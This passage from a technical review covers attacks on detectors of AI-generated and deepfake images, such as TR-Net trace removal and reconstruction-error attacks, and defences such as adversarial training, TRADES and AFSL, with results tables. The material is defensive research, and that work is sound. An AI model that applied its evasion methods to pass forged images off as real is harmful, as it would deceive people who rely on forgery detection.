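An attacker can avoid depending on one network by working only from fakes and photographs. *GANprintR* (2019), an early attempt, passes a fake through an autoencoder trained on real pictures to remove the GAN's fingerprint. This also softens the picture, so the researchers compared it with plain low-pass filtering and downsizing. They also trained a detector on fakes of reduced resolution. It made about as many errors on the autoencoder's output as a detector without that training, which they took as evidence that the attack had removed a fingerprint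 and not just fine detail.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Making DeepFakes more spurious*, went after three traces at once:

- Spatial anomalies are slight inconsistencies in texture or context that show up in the pixels.
- Spectral disparities are differences in frequency content, which the researchers attribute to upsampling.
- Noise fingerprints are patterns that remain after subtracting a denoised copy from each fake and averaging the leftovers over 2,000 fakes.

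TR-Net trains one network to rewrite fakes against three discriminators, which are trained to distinguish the rewritten fakes from photographs. One discriminator uses pixels, one uses the frequency spectrum and one uses filtered noise. A separate loss term keeps the rewritten picture close to the original. The rewriting network enlarges its feature maps by simple interpolation because the usual upsampling step would add a new trace.

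The training data paired each fake with the photograph it was made from or, for invented faces, with the most similar photograph available. The researchers used 60,000 pairs for training and another 6,000 for evaluation, with faces from ProGAN, the face-editing model STGAN and the face-swap collection DeepfakeTIMIT. TR-Net never used a detector's weights, scores or verdicts.

They tested six detectors in three conditions. One had ordinary training, one had also trained on blurred, cropped, compressed and noisy images, and one had also trained on TR-Net's own output with the correct labels. The table gives the share of fakes each detector caught:

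| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Degraded images added, attacked | TR-Net images added, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Pixels | 99.9% | 18.9% | 31.1% | 49.7% |
| Patch-CNN | Small regions of pixels | 92.1% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| DCTA | Frequencies | 90.7% | 30.2% | 44.7% | 72.6% |
| F³-Net | Frequencies, in two streams | 100.0% | 56.1% | 73.0% | 81.3% |
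| LF | Learned fingerprints | 91.6% | 14.0% | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| NF | Average noise fingerprint | 71.1% | 21.7% | 40.8% | 64.7% |
| Average | | 90.9% | 25.7% | 43.2% | 59.7% |

NF's results are the easiest to interpret because it measures only how well a picture's noise matches a stored fingerprint. Before the attack, it wrongly flagged 21.2% of photographs as fake. After the attack, it flagged 21.7% of the fakes, so at its threshold it could no longer separate the two. Xception flagged almost no photographs but still caught 18.9% of the attacked fakes, so TR-Net had not removed every cue Xception could use.

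F³-Net resisted best in every condition. This fits another finding by Liu and colleagues, that TR-Net moved the fakes' spectral features towards those of photographs less than it moved their pixel and noise features. They explain that the frequencies that carry a trace also carry the picture's content, so the attack cannot change them freely. The list of traces is also incomplete, because some detectors rely on remnants of the noise a generator starts from (see the section on blurred, compressed, edited and regenerated fakes).

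After training on TR-Net's images, the detectors caught fewer unattacked fakes, 66.8% on average, compared with 94.4% after the same kind of training on GANprintR's images. The GANprintR training also taught them to catch 92.3% of GANprintR's images. GANprintR had therefore left enough evidence in the picture, or added enough of its own, for a retrained detector to use, while TR-Net had left much less. Liu and colleagues suggest that TR-Net's images are so close to photographs that labeling them fake confuses the detector. The retraining results cover only fakes, so the 59.7% could partly reflect a higher rate of false alarms on photographs.

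Liu and colleagues also ran PGD attacks built on Xception, but those results are hard to use. The paper reports a PSNR of about 32 dB for a limit of 0.003, although that limit would guarantee at least 50 dB if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

TR-Net depends on suitable training data. When TR-Net was trained without ProGAN images, F³-Net caught 30.9% of the attacked ProGAN fakes instead of 20.1%, and image quality dropped. The attack also performed noticeably worse with less than about a quarter of the training data.

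### Raising the reconstruction error

With reconstruction detectors there is no need to guess the cue, because it is part of the formula. Demchenko and colleagues could therefore attack the cue directly. They tested three detectors on 300 fakes from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on 100 photographs. AEROBLADE uses the plain reconstruction error. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy,

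d(x, AE(x)) − d(F(x), AE(F(x))),

where AE is the autoencoder and F the blur, so that plain backgrounds, which are easy to rebuild in any picture, count for less. RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy. These corrections helped slightly, with RDD the most resistant and AEROBLADE the least, but none of the detectors withstood the attack.

All three detectors measure the reconstruction error with LPIPS, which is itself a neural network and can be fooled. Replacing LPIPS in the attack with the average of squared pixel differences made the attack considerably weaker, and it failed against HFI and RDD when those detectors used only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2. Part of the original attack's strength therefore probably came from fooling LPIPS. The attack on the encoder doesn't use LPIPS and still defeated the detectors, so the reconstruction itself is also vulnerable.

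The attack worked on detectors that used a different autoencoder from the one it targeted. *Fragile Reconstruction* reports that attacks also transfer between detection methods. Perturbations built on DIRE, LaRE² or AEROBLADE worked on the other two, even when those detectors had trained on fakes from another generator, and cut average accuracy to between 49% and 52%. The three detectors have little in common besides their reliance on reconstruction, so that shared cue probably explains the transfer, much as CLIP does for detectors that share it. The averages are a poor guide to a forger's chances of success because the attacked detectors tended to put every picture in one class, which may have been "fake".

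The same paper measures how easily the cue gives way. For a reconstruction feature φ, it computes

ρ(x) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖φ(x)‖₂,

the change caused by the attack relative to the original feature. Because of the division, this figure is easier to compare between detectors than the raw distance of Zhang and colleagues. For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the reconstruction error by nearly as much as there was to begin with. For LaRE², which measures the error in the compressed representation, it was clearly lower.

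An attack that hides one cue can also create another. RDD's second score measures how well Stable Diffusion 2 can denoise an image's compressed representation. On 100 unattacked Midjourney images, this score performed close to chance. It improved as the perturbation grew, especially under the attack on the encoder, because the perturbation pushed the images away from what the diffusion model had learned.

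### A brittle cue or a fragile network

A successful gradient attack shows that some combination of pixel changes lowers the detector's score. This is true of nearly every neural network, so the attack doesn't identify which cue the detector uses. To prove that a detector relies on a particular property, a researcher has to change that property alone and see the verdict change. Compressing a real photograph comes close to this standard, because a real photograph has no generator trace for compression to remove. The NF result also comes close, because that detector measures only the fingerprint.

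Carlini and Farid's attack changed StyleGAN's second input and left the finished pictures unaltered. Its success therefore shows that the detector relied on a cue that StyleGAN faces need not contain. An attack that perturbs finished pictures can't show this.

Even a genuine trace may be too faint to rely on. Suppose a generator leaves a fixed pattern that shifts each colour value by 2/255. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can subtract the whole pattern, and then no detector that uses only this pattern can catch the fake, however it was trained. An attacker limited to 1/255 can only halve the pattern, and a better detector might still find it. Developers therefore need to compare the size of a cue with the largest change they want the detector to withstand.

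### What to change

If the cue is an accident of the dataset, the remedy is to change the data. Grommelt and colleagues retrained detectors using only photographs of JPEG quality 96 and fakes compressed to the same quality. Average accuracy across generators, on images compressed at quality 95, rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. In a second experiment, they also matched the sizes of photographs and fakes, and accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin, although the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. These gains are on new generators and ordinary compression, and don't show that the detectors became harder to attack.

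Differences in file format between real and fake test images can distort a detector's results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one reconstruction detector on GenImage. The photographs had already been JPEG-compressed and the fakes had not, so further compression at first degraded the photographs less. Correcting for the file format changed the trend under compression but not the ranking of the generators. The improvement was real for BigGAN, whose small, enlarged images became easier to detect, with the AUC rising from 0.879 to 0.979.

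Differences in content can mislead a detector too. Stable Diffusion was trained on a web collection called LAION, while the photographs in GenImage come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to separate the styles of the two collections. Grommelt and colleagues recommend training detectors on the same photographs the generator was trained on. The results of Hou and colleagues suggest varying the exposure of both photographs and fakes during training, so that brightness no longer separates them. Developers could also add faces made with the StyleGAN setting that fooled the detector to the training data, labeled as fake.

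If the cue is genuine but smaller than the attacker's budget, the detector's design has to change, because more data of the same kind won't help. One option is to combine cues that an attacker can't easily hide at the same time, as RDD does with its two scores. However, Demchenko and colleagues tested this on only 100 images and didn't design an attack against both scores at once. Another option is to choose features that change less under attack, as LaRE²'s do compared with DIRE's.

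If the evidence is still in the picture and the network merely misreads it, retraining on attacked images is the natural remedy.

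## Retraining the detector on attacked images

Adversarial training inserts an attack into ordinary training. Normally, a developer looks for the weights θ that make the detector's average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss that remains after an attacker has altered every image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε.

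The inner maximum is the white-box attack described earlier, and the outer minimum is training. If the maximum loss for an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can make the detector misclassify it. In practice, developers know only the loss under the attack they ran, so a stronger attack within the same budget might still fool the detector.

### The algorithm

1. Take a batch of real and fake images with their labels.
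2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run K steps of PGD on each image against the detector's current weights.
4. Keep the true labels. A fake that now passes as real is still labeled fake, and a photograph that the detector now flags is still labeled real.
5. Compute the loss on the attacked images and adjust the weights once to lower it.
6. Repeat with the next batch. When an image comes round again, discard its old perturbation and compute a new one.

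The fifth step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the worst perturbation. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

They also found that the training attack has to be strong and the network large enough. Networks trained on FGSM images with a large perturbation budget overfitted to the narrow range of changes that FGSM makes. They did poorly on unattacked images and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same answer, a failure discussed in the next section.

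Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, give an idea of what to expect from retraining. An ordinarily trained network correctly classified 95.0% of unattacked images and 0% of images attacked with PGD at 8/255. After adversarial training with seven PGD steps, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

### What it costs

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and training with seven PGD steps took 5,418 minutes, about seven times as long.

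Their faster version uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. It trains on the same batch m times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation each time, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and the network correctly classified 46.8% of attacked images and 86.0% of unattacked ones. Larger values of m lowered accuracy on unattacked images.

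### Clean or attacked images, stored or fresh attacks

Many developers train on a mixture. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight:

½ · L(f(x), y) + ½ · L(f(x′), y).

On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced the error rate on unattacked digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, so it does not always lower accuracy on unattacked images.

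A developer can also attack a finished detector once, store the attacked images and add them to the training set. If training makes ten passes through the data and the attack takes seven steps, this takes seven steps per image, instead of the 70 needed to repeat the attack on every pass. But the stored images were made to fool the old detector, not the one being trained.

For example, suppose a developer attacks the toy linear detector at 8/255 and trains a new detector, with weights of the same size, on the stored images. The attack has moved each value in the stored fakes in the direction opposite to the sign of its old weight, and each value in the stored photographs in the same direction as that sign. The new detector can therefore learn the true label from the noise, and training favours weights with signs opposite to the old ones.

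If only 45% of the new weights have the same sign as the old ones, the transfer formula gives a logit drop of 9.4 × (2 × 0.45 − 1) = −0.94. The stored attack therefore raises a fake's logit by 0.94, which makes attacked fakes easier for the new detector to catch than untouched ones. A fresh attack would still lower the logit by 9.4, because the weights are as large as before. Stored attacks can also mislead in testing, as a later section explains.

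### What training does to a linear detector

With fresh attacks, the toy detector has to change in a more useful way. Let y be +1 for a fake and −1 for a photograph, so that the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·z)), where z is the logit. The worst perturbation reduces y·z by ε · m · n, as before, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to solve the inner maximum exactly, which turns the objective into

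min over w and b of the average of ln(1 + exp(ε · Σ|wᵢ| − y · z(x))).

This is ordinary training with every image's logit shifted toward the wrong class by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. In the toy detector, the shift equals the drop in logit calculated earlier, 9.4 at a budget of 8/255.

Dividing all the weights by ten doesn't solve the problem, because the logit's dependence on the image shrinks by the same factor. Training has to move weight from some values to others. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of fakes and photographs, and let dᵢ be half the difference between the average fake and the average photograph at value i. Averaged over all images, y·z minus the handicap is

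Σ (wᵢ · dᵢ − ε · |wᵢ|).

A weight can raise this sum only if |dᵢ| is larger than ε. If no |dᵢ| exceeds ε, the training loss is lowest when every weight is zero and the detector outputs 50% for every image.

The generator from the previous section adds a fixed pattern that shifts each colour value by 2/255. Here dᵢ is 1/255, so any budget above 1/255 makes the pattern useless to a linear detector. A forger who alters only fakes would need the full 2/255 to remove it. Training needs half as much because it also attacks the real photographs, so each group moves half the distance toward the other.

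This rule doesn't apply exactly to a deep network, which can use relations between pixels. But it helps explain why adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy. The training discourages the network from using any cue that an attacker could cancel within the budget, even one that works well on unattacked images.

Developers often add a separate penalty on Σ|wᵢ| to the loss to prevent overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training is gentler because it subtracts a multiple of the sum from the logit before the loss is computed. At 8/255, this lowers a fake's logit by 9.4, so a fake with a logit of 15 still adds almost nothing to the loss. A separate penalty would still apply however confident the detector became.

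### Choosing between clean and robust accuracy

TRADES, a widely used variant, lets the developer set the balance between accuracy on clean images and on attacked ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two parts. If a detector misjudges 10 of 100 images without any attack, and an attacker can flip its answer on another 30, its error rate under attack is 10% + 30% = 40%. The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

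L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term measures errors on clean images. The second measures how far an attacker can move the detector's output from its output on the clean image. The attack doesn't use the true label, so developers can also compute the second term on images of unknown origin, such as ordinary uploads to a platform. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the second term is at its minimum, with zero gradient, at the original image.

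On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of about 8/255, the parameter β had these effects:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. If β is too large, the detector can minimize the second term of the loss by giving every image the same answer, which an attacker cannot change.

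### Eleven ways to retrain five face-forgery detectors

In January 2026, Serrano and colleagues, who work at the defence company Thales, published a systematic test of adversarial training on face forgeries. They follow *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), which extended the DUMB scheme to adversarially trained models. They used five detectors:

- Xception is a standard convolutional network that works on pixels.
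- UCF separates forgery traces shared by many methods from those specific to one method.
- RECCE learns to reconstruct faces while it learns to classify them.
- SPSL looks for distortions in the phase of the frequency spectrum.
- SRM combines pixels with filtered high-frequency noise.

All five were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of videos with four kinds of face forgery. Serrano and colleagues then tested them on other videos from that collection and on Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a different face-swapping method. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with four steps, and FPBA (the frequency attack of Diao and colleagues), all at 9/255.

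Every hardened detector was trained from scratch on 80% clean images and 20% attacked images made in advance. The eleven strategies differ in what makes up the 20%. Seven use attacks built on the detector's own design: three with one attack, three with two, and one with all three. Three more use one attack built on all five designs. The last uses all three attacks on all five designs, so each of the 15 combinations of attack and design makes up only about 1.3% of the training images.

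This table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three attacks and five detectors. It leaves out the strategies with two attacks, for which the paper reports success rates only for the attack left out of training:

| Attacked images in training | FaceForensics++, same design (C1) | FaceForensics++, other design (C3) | Celeb-DF, same design (C5) | Celeb-DF, other design (C7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
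| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| FGSM, five designs | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| PGD, five designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, five designs | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three, five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

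Every strategy helped on FaceForensics++, and training on all three attacks cut the success rate of attacks built on the same design from 85.7% to 1.1%. On Celeb-DF, most strategies made the detectors easier to fool. Only the two FPBA strategies lowered the success rate in both Celeb-DF columns, and by no more than seven percentage points.

Hardening did little or no harm to accuracy on unattacked images. The average AUC on FaceForensics++ was 0.954 before hardening and between 0.943 and 0.955 after it. On Celeb-DF it rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. Training on attacked images may have kept the detectors from overfitting to FaceForensics++, as it seems to have kept Goodfellow's digit classifier from overfitting to its own training data.

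The Celeb-DF success rates are hard to interpret because they count every attacked image that the detector misjudged, including those it would have misjudged anyway. The detector's AUC is about 0.8, so it must misjudge many images without an attack. Serrano and colleagues report AUC on the unattacked images, not error rates at the threshold, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 53.0% to 58.4% after PGD training came from the attacks.

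### Protection against the attacks seen in training

The averages hide how narrow the protection is. These are the success rates on FaceForensics++ for attacks built on the detector's own design, averaged over the five detectors:

| Attack in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |

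In each case, the attack used in training almost stopped working, while the other two still succeeded about 30% to 50% of the time. After PGD training, FGSM still succeeded 31.1% of the time, even though it is a weaker attack with the same perturbation budget. A detector that resisted every change up to 9/255 would have resisted FGSM too, so the hardened detectors had probably learned to recognise the particular noise that PGD produces. Xception did better than the others here, with FGSM succeeding only 7.0% of the time.

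Detectors trained on two of the attacks were still vulnerable to the third, which succeeded 30% to 36% of the time on FaceForensics++ when built on the same design. On Celeb-DF, the left-out attack succeeded more often than before hardening in all three cases. For example, FPBA's success rate rose from 45.5% to 64.1% after training on PGD and FGSM.

*Realism to Deception* shows the same pattern for a different kind of change. *Realism to Deception* (2025) retrained an Xception detector on faces altered by three enhancement methods: a smoothing filter, a skin-softening tool called FabSoften, and FabSoften followed by the face-restoration network GFPGAN. The table gives AUC on FaceForensics++:

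| Enhancement in training | Tested on smoothing | Tested on FabSoften | Tested on FabSoften and GFPGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.579 | 0.384 | 0.213 |
| Smoothing | 0.897 | 0.452 | 0.244 |
| FabSoften | 0.693 | 0.919 | 0.234 |
| FabSoften and GFPGAN | 0.682 | 0.714 | 0.903 |

Training on the most damaging method gave some protection against the two milder ones, but training on a milder one barely helped against the most damaging. Serrano and colleagues likewise found that PGD training protected better against FGSM than FGSM training did against PGD. A developer who can train on only one attack should therefore choose the strongest.

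### Two traps in the DUMB results

Serrano and colleagues built all their test attacks on the original detectors, before hardening. C1 is white-box only for the original detectors, because the attacker doesn't have the hardened detectors' weights. The 1.1% success rate after training on all three attacks is therefore for old attacks that closely resemble the training images. The strategies with five designs have the same advantage in C3, since their training images included attacks on every design used in the tests. None of these figures measures how well the hardened detectors would resist an attacker who had downloaded them.

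The other trap is the attack mitigation rate, which Serrano and colleagues define as the relative fall in attack success:

(success before − success after) / success before.

The printed mitigation rates don't follow from the average success rates in the same table. For PGD training on Celeb-DF with the same design, success rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, a mitigation rate of −10%, but the paper prints +10.3%. For FPBA training, success fell from 53.0% to 47.5%, a mitigation rate of about +10%, but the paper prints −4.4%. The printed rates may be averages of rates computed separately for each detector and attack. We would rely on the success rates. The paper also reports that PGD training reduced success from 99.6% to 20.2%, but 99.6% is the rate for PGD alone and 20.2% is an average over three attacks. The comparable starting figure is 85.7%.

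### Fresh attacks on detectors of generated faces

*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) follows the algorithm at the start of this section more closely. They attacked each batch with PGD, using the detector's current weights, and counted the losses on clean and attacked images equally. Training a ResNet-50 took 15 hours instead of 3.3. They used three collections of real faces (CelebA, LFW and Selfie) and two of generated faces (SFHQ and SDFace).

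Training the ResNet on all five collections raised its accuracy on attacked images from 0% to between 71% and nearly 100%, depending on the collection. Its accuracy on unattacked images stayed above 99.7% on four collections but fell from 99.98% to 82.5% on SDFace.

The results were much worse when it trained on only one real and one generated collection. These are its accuracies on unattacked images:

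| Test images | LFW and SFHQ, ordinary training | LFW and SFHQ, hardened | CelebA and SDFace, ordinary training | CelebA and SDFace, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (real) | 94.4% | 1.6% | 100% | 99.98% |
| LFW (real) | 100% | 92.7% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Selfie (real) | 41.4% | 11.1% | 28.8% | 92.0% |
| SFHQ (fake) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |
| SDFace (fake) | 86.9% | 99.4% | 100% | 89.2% |

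The detector hardened on LFW and SFHQ classified more than 98% of CelebA photographs as fake, and the one hardened on CelebA and SDFace classified more than 98% of SFHQ fakes as real. Before hardening, both detectors had classified at least 94% of the same images correctly.

The first of these detectors was right on 64.5% of attacked SDFace images, up from 0%, without having trained on that collection. Sun and colleagues cite this as a success, but SDFace contains only fakes, and the detector also called most unfamiliar real photographs fake, so much of the 64.5% may come from a bias towards "fake". Each collection contains only real or only fake images, so a developer has to read the results for both kinds together.

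They also trained a detector on DIRE's reconstruction errors instead of pixels. After training on all five collections, it correctly classified at least 99.9% of attacked images in each. However, their algorithm computes the perturbation from the classifier's gradient before reconstructing the image, so the attack may not have accounted for the reconstruction. *Fragile Reconstruction* brought DIRE's accuracy close to zero with a longer PGD attack.

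### Comparing features instead of answers

Adversarial feature similarity learning (AFSL) builds on TRADES. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, wanted to keep attacked images close to their originals while keeping real and fake images apart. Their loss has three parts:

classification loss + 1 × [1 − sim(h(x), h(x′))] + 0.1 × sim(h(x_real), h(x_fake)).

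Here h(x) is the detector's internal features, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The second part pulls the features of an attacked image towards those of its original, whereas TRADES compares the detector's final outputs. The third part pushes apart the features of a real video and the fake paired with it.

Khan and colleagues tested this on RealForensics, a video detector that first learns from footage of real people talking. They trained it on three of the four forgery methods in FaceForensics++, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for each method. Training used PGD with five steps at 8/255, and the test used ten. The table gives average AUC. StatAttack is the exposure, blur and noise attack of Hou and colleagues, and the last column is an attack built on a surrogate:

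| Training | No attack | PGD | StatAttack | Surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.915 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.368 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.784 | 0.735 | 0.636 | 0.805 |
| TRADES | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| AFSL | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.739 | 0.875 |

AFSL does best in every column except the first, where ordinary training is slightly better. It leads TRADES by four to seven points, but it is hard to say how much of this depends on tuning, since changing β from 1 to 5 moved the results of TRADES on CIFAR-10 by about as much. On MesoNet, a small network that judges single frames, TRADES was slightly better than AFSL against StatAttack and a Carlini-Wagner attack.

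Most of the benefit comes from the second part of the loss. When Khan and colleagues used only the classification loss, the AUC under PGD was 0.010 on each of two other collections, DeeperForensics and FaceShifter. Adding the second part raised it to 0.813 and 0.791, respectively, and adding the third raised it to 0.836 and 0.817. These collections are an easier test than Celeb-DF because their face swaps were made from the same real videos as FaceForensics++, so the detector's training data already included similar images of real faces.

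Plain adversarial training reduced clean AUC by 13 points in this experiment but did not reduce it in the one by Serrano and colleagues. The designs and test conditions differ, but the most likely reason is that Serrano and colleagues used stored attacks on a fifth of the images. A detector can learn to recognise stored noise while still relying on its old cues, so its clean accuracy hardly changes.

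## Why adversarial training sometimes collapses into guessing

Training on fresh attacks can lower a detector's clean accuracy by far more than a few points. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues hardened four detectors at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and most of them then did little better than chance on ordinary images. Diao and colleagues had already noticed this collapse but had not explained it.

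The researchers tried PGD training, TRADES and randomised adversarial training, which also adds random noise to the network's weights so that it settles where small changes to them matter little. These are the accuracies on ProGAN test images, first without an attack and then under PGD:

| Detector | Ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.9% / 0% | 50.6% / 49.9% | 50.1% / 6.5% | 50.2% / 0.9% |
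| UnivFD | 98.8% / 0% | 69.6% / 0% | 95.5% / 0% | 98.3% / 0.2% |
| FreqNet | 95.8% / 0.1% | 57.8% / 45.3% | 50.6% / 8.4% | 50.7% / 0.5% |
| NPR | 95.7% / 0.2% | 51.5% / 51.5% | 51.5% / 16.2% | 50.8% / 0.4% |

PGD training lowered CNNSpot's accuracy on clean images from 99.89% to 50.63%. Counting GenImage as well, 17 of the 24 hardened detectors classified fewer than 58% of unattacked images correctly. A detector that calls every picture fake scores about 50% on a balanced test whether or not anyone attacks it, so the rise from zero to 49.9% under PGD attack is not evidence of progress.

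UnivFD failed differently on ProGAN, where it kept 95.49% accuracy on clean images after TRADES training but PGD still fooled it every time. If Zhang and colleagues trained only its linear layer, as its designers did, TRADES could not have made the underlying CLIP features more robust. On GenImage, TRADES cut UnivFD's clean accuracy to 56.81% without improving its accuracy against PGD.

During PGD training, the loss stayed around 0.69, or ln 2, which is the loss of a detector that gives every picture a 50% chance of being fake. In case a budget of 8/255 was too harsh, the researchers also trained CNNSpot at 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255, but its clean accuracy was still between 50.7% and 50.9%.

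### Information that never accumulates

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With equal numbers of photographs and fakes, the initial uncertainty about a picture's label Y is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mutual information I(Z; Y) between the network's features Z and the label ranges from 0, if the features are unrelated to the label, to 0.69, if they determine it completely.

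An attack shifts the features by ΔZ, to Z′ = Z + ΔZ. Adversarial training tries to make I(Z′; Y) as large as possible, and the researchers split that quantity in two:

I(Z′; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z).

I(Z; Y) is the information about Y in the clean features. I(ΔZ; Y | Z) is the additional information about Y in the shift, given the clean features.

They adversarially trained one ResNet-50 to detect fakes and another to tell dogs from cats, and tracked both parts during training. The part carried by the perturbation stayed low in both tasks. The clean part grew for dogs and cats but hovered around zero for fakes, and the total followed the same pattern. They conclude that adversarial training keeps a fake detector from learning even the cues in unattacked images.

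The split relies on an assumption that fails when an attack works well. Suppose a feature is +1 for fakes and −1 for photographs, and the attack shifts it by −1 for fakes and +1 for photographs. The attacked feature is then 0 for every picture, so I(Z′; Y) is 0. But the clean feature alone still determines the label, so the right-hand side is 0.69. The right-hand side is only an upper limit, because a sum can't contain more information about the label than its two parts seen separately.

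The mutual information graphs only replot the two loss curves. Nobody can compute the information in a large network's features exactly, so the researchers estimate I(Z; Y) as 0.69 minus the loss on clean images and I(Z′; Y) as 0.69 minus the loss on attacked images. They subtract the first estimate from the second to get the part carried by the perturbation. With a clean loss of 0.30 and an attacked loss of 0.55, for example, this gives −0.25, although real mutual information is never negative.

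In the experiment, the same network and procedure learned to separate dogs from cats. The collapse is therefore related to fake detection, though the evidence comes from one network design and one control task.

### An erased signal

The collapse can be explained more simply, without estimating information. If the earlier generator's pictures differ from photographs only by the fixed pattern of 2/255, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can subtract the pattern from every fake and add it to every photograph.

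The attacked fakes are now identical to untouched photographs, so the detector flags them only as often as it wrongly flags those photographs. Attacked photographs pass as real only as often as untouched fakes do. This means accuracy under attack can't exceed the error rate on clean images. For example, a detector that is right on 99% of clean images is right on at most 1% of attacked ones. Accuracy under attack also can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the images alone. The best any detector can do under attack is therefore 50% accuracy, with a loss of 0.69. This limit applies to every kind of detector, while the rule in the previous section covered only linear ones.

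If no cue survives the attack, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack can't add up to more than 100%. For 23 of the 24 hardened detectors, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD add up to at most about 103%. The exception is NPR after PGD training on GenImage, where 61.7% clean accuracy and 52.5% under PGD add up to 114.2%. The other 23 results are only weak evidence that no cue survives, because an ordinary detector with 99.9% clean accuracy and 0% under attack is also within the limit.

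The example also shows why the ratio of clean to attacked training images matters. If developers train on equal numbers of each, every picture appears as often labelled "real" as "fake", and the network can only guess. With four clean images for each attacked one, as in the DUMB experiment, each picture appears more often with its clean label, so the network learns that label and stays accurate on clean images.

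Adversarial training perturbs the photographs as well as the fakes, so even a budget of 1/255 can close a gap of 2/255 between them. This would explain the collapse at 1/255 if generators' traces are no larger than about 2/255. Training at 0.25/255 would test this, because it would leave three quarters of a 2/255 gap open.

Random noise should do little harm because it mostly cancels out, as it did with the toy detector. At a typical size of 8/255, the remainder is about a hundredth of the pattern's shift. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2026) confirmed this prediction in *Adversarial Mixture of Experts Post-Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*. When they replaced the attack with random noise of the same size, training converged normally at every strength they tried. With the attack itself, the information estimate stayed near zero.

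### Why erasure can't be the whole story

Actual fake images differ from photographs by more than one faint pattern. In Epoch AI's data, people often recognised images from early versions of Midjourney, and a change of 8/255 barely alters what a person sees, so some cue in those images must survive the attack. This argument is much weaker for generators released since 2025, whose images people recognise only slightly more often than by guessing.

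Erasure also can't fully explain why the loss on the training images stays at 0.69. Any photograph and any fake in the training set differ by far more than 16/255 at some pixel, so a large enough network could lower the loss by memorising the labels. Its failure to do so suggests that the size of the network or the course of training is partly responsible.

Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse in handwritten digit recognition, where the signal certainly survives the attack. After PGD training, their small networks assigned every image to the same class, while larger ones learned to resist it. A collapse by itself therefore doesn't prove that the attack has erased the signal.

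Reconstruction detectors provide a closer test, because researchers can measure how much of the cue an attack disturbs. *Fragile Reconstruction* applied adversarial training to two of them, with fakes from four generators:

| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
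| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

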